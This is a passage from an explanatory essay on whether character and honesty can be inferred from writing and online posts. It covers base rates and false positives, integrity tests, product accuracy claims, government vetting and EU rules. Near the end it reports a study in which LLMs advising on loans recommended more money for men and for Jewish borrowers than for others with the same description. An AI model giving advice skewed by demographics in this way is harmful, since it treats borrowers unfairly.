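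Before LLMs came into wide use, more closely tailored applications reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. An application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Once LLMs were widely used, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the workers they hired would complete the job. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

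Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications revealed nothing. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These simulated figures concern ability, not character.

The same reasoning applies to writing treated as a sign of character. A thoughtful apology used to require someone to consider what they had done and how the other person felt, but a chatbot can now draft one in seconds. In Kim's experiment, strangers' ratings of short written answers predicted cheating, but the participants wrote those answers in a laboratory. A job applicant writing at home could ask an LLM to write a regretful account of the applicant's past mistake.

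Swearing and hedging were among the signals in Pang and colleagues' Twitter study. An AI editor may remove both from a person's posts, which would change the scores predicted by a model trained on older posts, even though the person's character hasn't changed.

Getting help from AI is not itself a sign of dishonesty. Someone who writes in African American English might reasonably ask an LLM for a standard English version to avoid the bias that Hofmann and colleagues found. An employer who marked down applicants for AI-assisted writing could penalise the people whom that bias had already harmed. Employers would do better to rely less on polish and ask about specific events that someone else can confirm.

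### Which checks need inside data

Anyone who can submit material to a model can run some of these checks, but others require information that usually only the company that produces the score could collect.

| Question | Check | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does dialect affect the score? | Score the same posts in two dialects | Access to the model and an accurate translation |
| Does appearance affect it? | Score the same profile with different photos | Access to the model |
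| Can people raise it cheaply? | Score posts before and after an LLM rewrites them | Access to the model |
| Does it reflect the impression people want to make? | Test whether desired impressions predict scores among equally honest people | Volunteers' posts, desired impressions and acquaintances' ratings |
| Does it mean the same in every group? | Compare scores and criterion results across groups | The criterion and group membership for a large sample |
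| Does it still work now that people know about it? | Repeat the original test on current users | Records of their later conduct |

A parent could run the first three checks on an LLM in an afternoon. They should submit each version several times and average the results, and also make trivial changes, as Abdullah and Orji did with favourite colours, to see how much the score varies when nothing relevant has changed. A dialect effect is convincing only if it is clearly larger than this variation. Passing these checks is not evidence that the score measures character, since a service that gave every babysitter 3 out of 5 would pass them all.

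Comparing groups takes far more data. If a score correlates 0.22 with honesty in one group and 0.11 in another, a researcher needs about 1,200 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Outsiders seldom know each person's group, and having an LLM guess is a poor substitute. In Zaman and Garimella's data, the LLM was right about only 76% of the people it labelled as women and 79% of those it labelled as men. An auditor who used those labels would measure only about 55% of any real gap between men's and women's scores, assuming the labelling errors were unrelated to the scores.

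Even the company may lack the records needed for the last check. If its app rejects every babysitter with a low score, the company never learns how those sitters would have treated the children. To find out, it would have to accept some of them despite their scores, or follow up the ones who found work elsewhere.

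## Deciding about one person: error rates and base rates

A correlation describes how well a score ranks a large group, but a parent or employer has to accept or reject one person. They need to know how often they would wrongly accept or wrongly reject someone, which depends on the base rate as well as the score's accuracy.

### Measures of error

Suppose a service flags some people as dishonest and clears the rest. Its sensitivity is the share of dishonest people it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest people it clears. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are dishonest. Vrieze explains in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* that sensitivity and specificity give the chance of a result when we already know what a person is like, whereas a user has the result and wants to know what the person is like.

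Bayes' rule makes that conversion. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the service flags a dishonest person than an honest one:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the number of dishonest people for each honest one:

odds after a flag = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 is four times as likely to appear for a dishonest person as for an honest one, so it multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 4. If one person in five is dishonest, the flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:4, and half of the people flagged are dishonest. If one person in 101 is dishonest, it raises the odds from 1:100 to 4:100, and about 4% of the people flagged are dishonest.

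Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that an efficient test must produce more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. When most people are honest, relying on the base rate means clearing everyone. Compared with that policy, each correct flag adds one correct decision and each wrong flag removes one, so flagging produces more correct decisions only if more than half of the people flagged are dishonest. This standard treats flagging an honest person and clearing a dishonest one as equally bad, which they often aren't.

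### Flagging the least honest tenth

The Twitter model's predictions correlated 0.22 with self-rated honesty. If we generously assume that a score correlates 0.22 with actual honesty and that both follow a bell curve, a service that flags the lowest-scoring tenth of 1,000 people would flag 100, and about 18 of them would belong to the least honest tenth. Picking 100 people at random would include 10 from that tenth on average.

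Of the 100 people flagged, only 18 belong to the least honest tenth, and another 82 people who belong to it go unflagged. About 35 of those flagged are more honest than average, and about 4 are in the most honest tenth. The sensitivity is 18% and the specificity 91%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2. A flag therefore raises the odds that a person is in the least honest tenth from 1:9 to about 2:9.

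The result is weaker for conduct. Suppose the score correlates only 0.055 with honest behaviour, which is the rough estimate for tweets and cheating. About 12% of the people flagged would then be among the 10% who behave least honestly.

### Searching for rare dangers

A far more accurate test can give a worse result when the base rate is low. Suppose one person in 1,000 is dangerous, and a test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 100,000 people, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous people. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless people, or 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 people flagged are dangerous, about 1.8%.

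Both results are informative. A flagged person is about 18 times as likely to be dangerous as the average person screened, and only about one in 9,500 of the people who pass is dangerous.

Even a better test produces mostly false positives when it screens a huge population for a rare threat. Suppose a chatbot service has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning serious violence, and its test has 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The test would flag 990 of the 1,000, along with about a million harmless people. If the company referred every flagged user to the police, it would report about 1,000 harmless people for each one planning violence. Officials who screen visa applicants for rare threats have the same problem.

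For half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one in a million harmless people. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the company would have to test about 3 million people it knew to be harmless and get no false alarms.

### What a second test adds

The usual remedy is to test flagged people again. In the example with one dangerous person in 1,000, suppose a second test has the same accuracy and makes its mistakes independently. It flags 5% of harmless people whether or not the first test flagged them, and 90% of dangerous people on the same terms. Applied to the 5,085 people already flagged, it flags 81 of the 90 who are dangerous and about 250 of the 4,995 who are harmless. About 24% of the people flagged twice are dangerous. In odds, the calculation is

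1/999 × 18 × 18 ≈ 0.32

The improvement also raises the number of dangerous people missed, from 10 of the 100 with the first test alone to 19 with both. With a billion users, about half of the flags remaining after a second independent test of equal quality would be correct.

Two scores computed from the same posts are not independent. If a harmless man quotes violent song lyrics, both models may misread them in the same way. Suppose the second model flags 95% of the dangerous people whom the first flagged, but also 80% of the harmless ones. The share of flagged people who are dangerous then rises only from 1.8% after the first flag to 2.1% after the second. The second flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, instead of the 18 it would have if the models' errors were independent.

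A human reviewer who reads only the flagged posts has a similar problem, though they may recognise the song. A better second test uses evidence with different sources of error. For a babysitter, this could be a conversation with a family she has worked for, provided the family hasn't already seen the score.

### The record of integrity tests

Employers have used written tests of honesty to make such decisions for decades. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes two main kinds of integrity test. Overt tests ask about honesty directly, for example whether taking small items home from work is stealing. Personality-based tests ask less obvious questions, such as how often the applicant blushes. Use of both grew after a 1988 federal law barred most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector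 tests. By 1990, according to FindLaw, an estimated 6,000 organisations were giving up to 5 million integrity tests a year.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), which pooled 665 correlations from studies covering more than 500,000 people. A journal version appeared as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). In studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job, scores correlated 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of performance. Overt tests correlated 0.39 with a broad range of misconduct, such as absenteeism and disciplinary problems, but only 0.13 with theft reported or recorded by someone other than the employee. Ones and colleagues adjusted these figures upwards to allow for imperfect measures of conduct and for the narrower range of scores among people who get hired.

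*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) found much lower correlations in 104 studies that met stricter standards. Corrected only for unreliable measures of conduct, the correlation with job performance was 0.15. For misconduct it was 0.42 when workers reported their own behaviour, but 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. Studies by test publishers found a correlation of 0.27 with job performance, compared with 0.12 in other studies.

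The two groups did not settle their disagreement. Ones and colleagues objected in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that the newer analysis covered only part of the available data. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Sackett and Schmitt could not explain the gap in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (2012), because neither group had fully documented the results it used. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues averaged the two sets of findings and put the correlation between integrity test scores and job performance at 0.31. That is a reasonable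 working figure, but it may be the average of a correct estimate and an incorrect one.

The correlations do not show how many honest people fail the tests. To find out, the Office of Technology Assessment examined five studies in which employers tested applicants, hired them regardless of the result, and later recorded who was caught stealing or doing something similarly dishonest.

| People hired | Failed the test | Later caught, among those who failed | Later caught, among those who passed |
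|---|---|---|---|
| 3,790 | 2,220 | 75 (3.4%) | 16 (1.0%) |
| 801 | 329 | 11 (3.3%) | 10 (2.1%) |
| 527 | 354 | 28 (7.9%) | 5 (2.9%) |
| 479 | 238 | 16 (6.7%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| 61 | 11 | 3 (27.3%) | 3 (6.0%) |

In every study, employers caught a larger share of the people who had failed than of those who had passed. But 73% to 97% of those who failed were never caught. In the largest study, the test flagged 82% of the people later caught but also 58% of everyone else, so a failed test had a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

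An employer could still find such a test attractive. If the company in the largest study had hired only people who passed, the share of its staff caught stealing would have fallen from 2.4% to 1.0%. But it would have needed about 9,150 applicants to fill the same 3,790 jobs.

Test publishers point out that many thieves escape detection, so some of the people who failed and were never caught may have been guilty. This is a fair objection, but undetected theft would have to be very common for most of the people who failed to be guilty. Suppose the company in the largest study caught only one thief in ten, and the others failed the test at the same rate as those it caught. There would then be 910 thieves, of whom 750 failed. The other 1,470 of the 2,220 people who failed, about two thirds, would still be honest. If undetected thieves are also better at passing the test, even more of the people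 who failed would be honest.

Results look better when the outcome is common. In a study of 169 hotel workers, 70% of those who failed the test later lost or left their jobs, compared with 42% of those who passed. A failed test had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, and about half of all the workers lost or left their jobs. If only 2.4% had, the same likelihood ratio would mean that 5% of those who failed lost or left their jobs, instead of 70%. People also lose or leave jobs for many reasons other than dishonesty.

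Using data from 60,415 people, Babchishin and Helmus (2015) showed in *The influence of base rates on correlations* that rare outcomes also lower correlations. In the largest theft study, the correlation between failing the test and being caught stealing was only 0.08. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 0.27 if half of the workers were caught. The low correlation between integrity tests and theft therefore partly reflects how few thieves employers catch, so a buyer should ask for the counts as well as the correlation.

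The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the research did not show that integrity tests reliably predict dishonesty at work. The tests' publishers had conducted all five theft studies. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1991) replied in *Integrity Testing* that experts considered the government report scientifically flawed, and that the Office itself had accepted that no better alternative existed. Jones and Harris worked for companies that sold the tests, and independent researchers have since found lower correlations than publishers have.

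### When a weak predictor improves the average

Ones and colleagues have a stronger reply to the complaint about honest people who fail. They argue that the complaint assumes an employer without a test would hire everybody. If there are more applicants than jobs, the employer has to reject many honest people anyway, and any valid test reduces both kinds of mistake.

The argument is correct for a fixed number of jobs, even with a score as weak as the Twitter model's. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs, and the employer wants to avoid the least honest tenth. If it chose by lottery, it would hire about 50 of those 100 people and reject about 450 of the other 900. If it instead hired the top half on a score that correlates 0.22 with honesty, it would hire about 35 of the 100 and reject about 435 of the 900, so about 15 jobs would go to other applicants instead of the least honest.

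In *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting infrequent behavior"*, Martin and Terris accept that the false-alarm objection has merit in some situations but consider it generally inappropriate in hiring. The objection clearly has merit where nobody needs to be rejected. An app can list every honest babysitter, and the police have no quota of people to investigate, so each false alarm adds harm that the organisation could have avoided by doing nothing.

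To be useful in hiring, the score also has to be valid for these applicants and this job, and it has to improve on the method the employer would otherwise use, which is seldom random selection. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) found that formal rules usually predicted at least as well as informal judgement. This supports combining good evidence by a fixed formula, but it does not show that a score from someone's posts is good evidence. The employer also has to make enough decisions for the average to matter, as a lender choosing among thousands of loans does.

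The employer and its customers receive most of the benefit, while the honest people whom the score misjudges are harmed. That harm grows when many employers use the same score. Suppose an honest applicant tries five employers, each of which rejects 48% of honest applicants, as in the example with 500 jobs. If the employers' errors are independent, about 3% of honest applicants will be rejected by all five. If all five employers buy the same score and apply the same cut-off, 48% of honest applicants will be rejected by all five.

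The Office of Technology Assessment argued that interviews and references are also imperfect, but are less likely than integrity tests to be wrong about the same person every time. It added that failing an honesty test carries more stigma than failing an arithmetic test, because no job calls for dishonesty. People who fail at arithmetic can also study and try again, but a reformed thief who truthfully answers a question about past theft may score lower than one who lies. A score computed from old posts has the same disadvantage, because the posts stay the same even if the person has changed.

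### Setting a threshold from the costs

Where there is no fixed number of places, someone has to decide how likely dishonesty must be before they act. Let *p* be the probability that a person is dishonest, *F* the cost of acting against an honest person, and *M* the cost of missing a dishonest one. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

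*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is Meehl and Rosen's standard for counting correct decisions. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%.

The threshold depends on whose costs the decision-maker counts. Suppose an online marketplace loses $2,000 when it accepts a seller who cheats, and $100 in fees when it bans an honest one. If it counts only its own losses, it should ban anyone whose probability of cheating is above about 5%, and it could ban up to 19 honest sellers for each cheat and still save money. If a ban also costs an honest seller $1,900 in income, counting that loss raises the threshold to 50%.

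The user of a continuous score can choose the cut-off. The table covers 10,000 people, 1,000 of them in the least honest tenth, and uses a score that correlates 0.22 with honesty. The last column shows how bad one kind of error must be relative to the other for each cut-off to be the right one. This ratio depends on the probability that a person exactly at the cut-off is in the least honest tenth, which is lower than the average probability for everyone flagged.

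| Share flagged | Correctly flagged | Positive predictive value | Missed | Right if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1% | 24 of 100 | 24% | 976 | About 4 times a false alarm |
| Lowest 10% | 180 of 1,000 | 18% | 820 | About 6 times a false alarm |
| Lowest 50% | 653 of 5,000 | 13% | 347 | About 10 times a false alarm |

A strict cut-off misses almost everyone in the least honest tenth, while a loose one flags thousands of people outside it. Changing the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better evidence.

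The harm from a mistake also depends on the action taken. An extra question does an honest person very little harm, so the threshold for asking one is much lower than for a rejection or a report to the authorities. Rhode Island law makes a related distinction. According to FindLaw, employers there may use integrity tests, but not as the primary basis for an employment decision.

A weak score will rarely change the decision of a parent who has only one candidate and would otherwise stay at home. Suppose 2 babysitters in 100 would mistreat a child, a flag doubles the odds that a candidate is one of them, and a pass multiplies those odds by 0.9. The probability is then 3.9% after a flag and 1.8% after a pass. If hiring such a sitter is less than about 25 times as bad as turning away a good one, the parent should hire the candidate even after a flag. If it is more than about 54 times as bad,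 as many parents would say, the parent should stay at home even after a pass. The score can change the decision only between those two ratios, and a parent outside that range would do better to spend the $24.99 and the time on calling families who have employed the sitter.

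## Checking the claims of products and government screening programmes

Anyone thinking of buying a character score usually has to start from an accuracy figure that the seller chose. A buyer can ask six questions about it:

1. Accurate at what? "Predicts behaviour" could mean forecasting a particular act, ranking candidates or describing a personality.
2. Against which criterion? Later conduct is a harder test than a questionnaire or a customer's approval.
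3. On whom? The people tested should be new to the model and similar to those it will score.
4. Compared with what simple baseline? This could be always predicting the most common outcome, or using the evidence the buyer already has.
5. How stable? The same person should get much the same score from a different file or a month later.
6. Checked by whom? A seller has reasons to publish its best result.

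A government agency that screens people should be able to answer the same questions.

### Thorsten-4 and its 90% accuracy

On 12 November 2026, the New York startup millionways launched Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026), the model uses interview transcripts, emails or chats supplied by customers to assess people on 50 traits in areas such as motivation and decision-making. The company reports 90% predictive accuracy and says it checked the model against established psychological assessments and participants' later behaviour.

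Later behaviour is the right thing to test predictions against, but the figure is hard to interpret until millionways specifies which behaviour. If nine in ten new employees stay for a year, a program that always predicts "will stay" is 90% accurate. If the figure instead refers to how often the program places people in the correct half on a trait, and scores follow a bell curve, its predictions would need a correlation of about 0.95 with the trait. MoveTheNeedle.news cites a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people in which counts of different kinds of words explained about 5% of the variation in self-reported Big Five traits, a correlation of about 0.22. A newer model may do much better than word counts, but 0.95 is hardly plausible.

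The company's descriptions of the model also conflict. Its research page says that Thorsten does not infer intent, but the launch announcement says that Thorsten-4 predicts it.

Millionways emphasises its data, which came from more than 7,000 participants and includes 35 million words that psychologists annotated. A large training set doesn't establish accuracy on new people. A buyer should also ask whether the same psychologists made the assessments used to test the model. If they did, the model could do well by reproducing their opinions.

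The other evidence doesn't test character any better. The company cites a 37% investment return, but this came from a simulation that left out trading costs. Several executive search firms compared the model's readings with their own assessments, but the model and the recruiters could agree because both respond to confident speech. MoveTheNeedle.news points out that, to test the readings, researchers would have to follow candidates after they were hired.

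A study by Pieter Viljoen Bronkhorst and Jurgen Becker answers more of the six questions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* that they trained a model on 15,411 job applicants' written answers to simulated business problems, then tested it on 1,168 new applicants from 52 organisations. Its scores for the new applicants correlated 0.63 with those of three experienced human assessors. In training, about 92% of the behavioural signals the model picked out were correct. A seller could truthfully advertise that 92%, even though the model's scores share only about 40% of their variance with the assessors' scores. The study also has limits. Bronkhorst works for an assessment firm, and because the applicants wrote their answers for a test, the study is not evidence about emails or posts.

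### An audit of two hiring tools

Outsiders can test a tool's stability without the seller's help. For *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) spent about $3,000 on subscriptions to Humantic AI and Crystal, two tools that predict job candidates' personalities from résumés and LinkedIn profiles. Humantic AI claimed an accuracy of 80% to 100%. Crystal claimed 80%, based partly on users' own ratings of their profiles. After a week, Humantic AI noticed the audit and offered to collaborate, but the researchers declined because they wanted to remain independent.

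The researchers submitted material from 94 graduate students at New York University and compared how the tools ranked the students under different conditions. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.90, a common minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals. The table gives the range of correlations across traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except that a month had passed | Identical scores | 0.96 to 1.00 |
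| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | As low as 0.09 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Only Crystal's scores depended much on file format. Two students scored about 30 for "Steadiness" with a plain-text résumé and about 60 with a PDF, while two others scored about half as much with a PDF as with plain text.

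Switching from a résumé to a LinkedIn profile affected scores far more, yet both tools let recruiters compare one candidate's résumé score with another's LinkedIn score.

The companies could reply that the two sources contain different information and that people update their profiles. Students on similar courses may also resemble one another, which would lower the correlations. These points are reasonable, but they don't justify treating the sources as interchangeable, and they can't explain why using a PDF would change someone's personality score. Rhea and colleagues ran the tests in 2020 and 2021, so a buyer should repeat them on the current versions of the products.

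The audit also found that Humantic AI sometimes scored the wrong material. Once it had processed a document containing both an email address and a LinkedIn link, it returned the same personality profile whenever that address appeared, even on a résumé that was otherwise blank. In one case it linked a candidate's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the candidate had listed as a reference. If the reference later applied for a job, the employer could receive the candidate's personality profile instead.

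Even perfectly stable scores would not have made either tool valid. Both tools reported results on DiSC, a four-trait personality system whose own website recommends against using it to screen job applicants.

### Airbnb's patent on trustworthiness

In 2017 Airbnb bought Trooly, a startup that searched public records and online services for signs that someone might be a troublemaker. Fortune (2017) reported that Trooly displayed the results on a scorecard, as an alternative to conventional background checks. The purchase gave Airbnb a patent, *Determining trustworthiness and compatibility of a person*, which describes how such a score could work.

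The software collects posts, web pages and database entries that may concern a person, and gives each document an identity score based on how well its details match that person. It then looks for words, images and links associated with particular traits and behaviours, weights them and combines the results. The traits include conscientiousness, narcissism, "goodness" and "badness". The behaviours include crime, sex work, civil litigation and writing "online content with negative language". A rule-based or machine learning system turns all this into one trustworthiness score. If a second person indicates that they trust the first, the software adjusts the first person's score according to the second person's.

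According to the patent, the score could predict whether someone would be a bad actor in dealings with others and whether other users would write negative comments about them. The second prediction is about reputation, so a guest who complains about broken heating may get a bad review without having done anything wrong. Similarly, people involved in civil litigation include tenants who sue to recover a deposit. The adjustment for other people's scores also means that someone's score could depend on who vouches for them.

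An inventor can patent a scoring method without showing that its scores predict conduct, and companies don't use everything they patent. EPIC's *In re Airbnb*, the privacy group's February 2020 complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, alleged that Airbnb secretly rated customers with a patented method. An Airbnb spokesperson said that owning a patent does not necessarily mean the company implements it, according to Travel Weekly's *Airbnb can now scan guests on social media for psychopathic tendencies*. Airbnb does score every reservation for risk, but this doesn't establish the headline's suggestion that it scores guests for psychopathy.

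### US rules for background reports

EPIC also argued that Airbnb's scores were consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on background checks. The Act covers information about a person's "character", "general reputation" and "personal characteristics", so it can cover a character score. But it applies only if the company assembles or evaluates the information to supply reports to third parties, for purposes such as hiring, credit or insurance. A company that sells scorecards to employers fits this definition much better than one that scores customers for its own use, even if both run the same software.

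An employer who buys such a report must tell the applicant in writing and get written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The company that produced the report must investigate disputes and follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". These duties don't arise in the same way when an employer reads an applicant's public posts itself.

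*Employers Are Using AI To Screen Job Seekers' Online Presence* (Michelle, 2026) reports that more employers are adopting tools that analyse applicants' public posts before making an offer. The right to see a report helps most when the report contains facts. An applicant can prove that a threatening post came from someone else with the same name, but can't easily dispute a score such as "integrity: 2 out of 5". The accuracy rule concerns the information about the person and doesn't expressly require a study showing that low scorers steal more. Employers should therefore ask for the posts behind any flag and let the applicant explain them.

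New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias and to tell applicants about the tools. A bias audit does not show that a tool's predictions are valid, because a tool can treat all groups alike while predicting nothing.

### The plan for automated "extreme vetting"

In January 2017, President Trump's first travel ban called for screening to assess whether applicants were likely to become positively contributing members of society and whether they intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then sought machine learning software to make these judgements from social media and other sources. *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019) explains that the software would have given each visa applicant a red or green light, and that ICE also wanted to keep monitoring people after they arrived.

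The two predictions had different faults. There is no agreed criterion for being a positive contributor, so a developer would have had to train the model on somebody's opinion of past immigrants. A terrorist attack is a much clearer criterion, but attacks are so rare that the positive predictive value would have been close to zero.

More than 50 technologists opposed the plan in a letter, writing that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments" of the traits ICE wanted to measure (quoted in the Brennan Center's *ICE Abandons Efforts for Social Media Vetting Algorithm*, 2018). ICE withdrew its request for the software in May 2018 because, it said, it could find no "out of the box" product of the quality it wanted. It withdrew without saying that the critics were right, and could therefore try again with better software. LLMs now read posts far better than the software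 of 2018 did, but the criterion is still missing and terrorism is still rare.

ICE instead gave General Dynamics a $113 million contract for work that included 180 analysts to read the social media of people the Department of Homeland Security had already identified as leads. Visa checks continued to use an older program called PATRIOT, which applies fixed rules to check applicants against government databases and returns a red or green result. An officer reviews each result before a consular officer makes the final decision. Unlike the abandoned software, which would have predicted what people were going to do, PATRIOT looks for existing records.

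Using people instead of software doesn't guarantee useful results. Sharma describes a 2017 report by the department's Inspector General on four earlier pilots of social media screening. Each did poorly at finding derogatory information, producing useful leads, or even matching accounts to applicants with confidence.

### Good moral character and social media checks

People applying for US citizenship have to show "good moral character". In August 2025, US Citizenship and Immigration Services issued *Restoring a Rigorous, Holistic, and Comprehensive Good Moral Character Evaluation Standard*, telling its officers to assess this more broadly. The National Law Review reports that officers must consider positive evidence, such as community involvement, family responsibilities, education and paying taxes, as well as misconduct. An officer makes this judgement, rather than software calculating it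 as a score.

Applicants for naturalization must show by a preponderance of the evidence that their character matches "the standards of average citizens" where they live. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS announces more rigorous standard to evaluate good moral character for naturalization* contrasts this with the earlier requirement to show that good character was more likely than not. "Preponderance of the evidence" means "more likely than not", so the change is in what officers look for, not in the standard of proof. "Average citizens" is a vague criterion. USCIS could measure how consistently officers apply it by having two officers judge the same files separately and publishing how often they agree.

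The agency issued another memo on 4 November 2026, according to Indo American News' *New USCIS guidance on good moral character determination for N-400 application* (2026). The agency may ask applicants for letters from neighbours, employers or others who can vouch for them (El Cronista, *US citizenship applicants could face neighborhood investigations under new USCIS guidance*, 2026). In August, it had already resumed neighbourhood investigations in some cases to verify applicants' information independently (Hindustan Times, *Seeking US citizenship?*, 2026).

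Neighbours know something about how a person behaves offline, which posts may not show. But applicants will ask people who think well of them to write letters, a hostile neighbour may be prejudiced, and acquaintances barely agree about how honest someone is. An officer would learn more by asking neighbours about specific facts than by asking whether the applicant is a good person.

Officers making these decisions can also read digital traces themselves. According to *Can a LinkedIn request affect your US citizenship?* (Chowdhury, 2026), USCIS allegedly used LinkedIn connection requests to question one applicant's character, and a lawyer has challenged the agency's position. A connection request shows that someone tried to make contact, often with a stranger, and is very weak evidence of honesty or dishonesty. If the allegation is true, USCIS made the same mistake a model could make.

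The US also screens visitors. Since 2019, the State Department has asked most visa applicants for the social media names they used in the previous five years. In 2025, it told students, exchange visitors and many skilled workers to make their profiles public for review. That December, US border officials proposed making social media details compulsory for travellers who don't need a visa. Collecting account names is not the same as scoring character, so anyone checking these programmes should ask each agency separately whether software ranks or flags the accounts before an official sees them.

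Some of this screening concerns opinions. In its guidance, USCIS now tells officers to look for "anti-Americanism". The Associated Press, quoted by the law firm Fredrikson, concluded that vetting has moved beyond criminal history and security risks into personal beliefs. Immigration lawyers are advising companies to counsel foreign employees about what they post. As more employees follow that counsel, their posts will become weaker evidence even of their opinions.

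### Social scoring in China and the EU's bans

China does not give every citizen a single score based on their behaviour, including what they post online, though many people believe it does. "Social credit" is a name for many separate systems, a large part of which concern whether companies obey regulations. The best-known one for individuals is a court blacklist of people who are able to comply with judgments, such as orders to repay a debt, but fail to do so. The courts can stop them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. The blacklist can do serious harm, but it records a specific legal failure rather than a trait inferred from someone's posts. Some cities, such as Rongcheng, have also run points schemes. Residents of Rongcheng started with 1,000 points.

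The EU's AI Act bans some social scoring by companies as well as governments, and a score doesn't have to be national to break the law. The ban applies when an AI system evaluates people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personality. The score must also lead to unfavourable treatment that meets at least one of two conditions:

- it happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from
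- it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity

A landlord who rejected tenants because an AI system rated their character from years of jokes on a gaming forum could well meet both conditions. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of an insurer that uses unrelated bank data on people's spending to price life insurance. Scoring people for a specific, lawful purpose with relevant data remains legal, so an ordinary credit score doesn't automatically break the ban.

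A separate ban covers AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on someone's personality traits and characteristics to assess the risk that they will commit a crime. It doesn't apply to software that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Police could therefore use AI to sort the messages of a suspect whom witnesses had identified, but not to predict from someone's posts alone that they will commit a crime. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban can cover private companies acting for the police, but generally not a company that profiles customers to protect its own business. Both bans took effect in February 2025.

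Most hiring tools fall under less strict rules. The Act classifies AI that screens job applicants as high-risk, and MoveTheNeedle.news reports that transparency and human oversight requirements for these systems start on 2 December 2027. The Act already bans inferring employees' emotions from biometric data such as tone of voice, except for medical or safety reasons, but the guidelines allow inferring them from written text. An employer could therefore break the law by analysing an interview recording for emotion, yet legally analyse the transcript, whether or not anyone has shown that the results predict the candidate's behaviour.

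## How an AI system can decide how far to trust its users

An AI assistant has to decide how far to trust its user each time it gets a request, whereas an employer usually screens an applicant once. A question about picking locks may come from a locksmith, a novelist or a burglar, and the assistant usually can't check which. Users also ask assistants how far to trust other people, and research on this advice gives some idea of how LLMs use information about character.

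### Advice about people with stated qualities

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, asked five models from OpenAI and Google for advice about a manager, a friend who wanted a business loan, a friend founding a charity, a trip guide and a babysitter. Each description presented the person as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, the three parts of trustworthiness in Mayer and colleagues' model. It also gave the person's sex, one of three ages and one of three religions. The researchers ran each of the 144 combinations 12 times for every model and scenario, for a total of 43,200 simulations. They also asked 1,000 people about some of the descriptions.

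In the babysitter scenario, the models and the people decided how many hours to leave a child with the sitter, then rated the sitter on the three qualities. The table shows how closely the ratings correlated with the hours.

| Quality | Range across the five models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.60 to 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Benevolence | 0.51 to 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Integrity | 0.66 to 0.86 | 0.43 |

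The descriptions affected the models' ratings more than people's. Describing a manager as competent rather than incompetent raised the models' competence ratings by 3.58 points and people's by 1.57. Some of the difference in the correlations comes from the design, because one model answering 12 times will vary less than 12 different people. The models were better at separating competence from honesty, which the researchers had varied independently. People tended to assume that a competent manager was also honest (r = 0.54), while the models' ratings of the two qualities were much less correlated (r = 0.00 to 0.35).

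The models were also more affected than people by demographic facts, mainly when money was involved. Most of the models recommended lending a man about $5,000 more than a woman with the same description, and they favoured Jewish borrowers by roughly $2,000 to $14,000. They showed little such bias in the babysitter scenario. People's biases were weaker and less consistent, but the study had only 200 people in each scenario and could have missed moderate biases.

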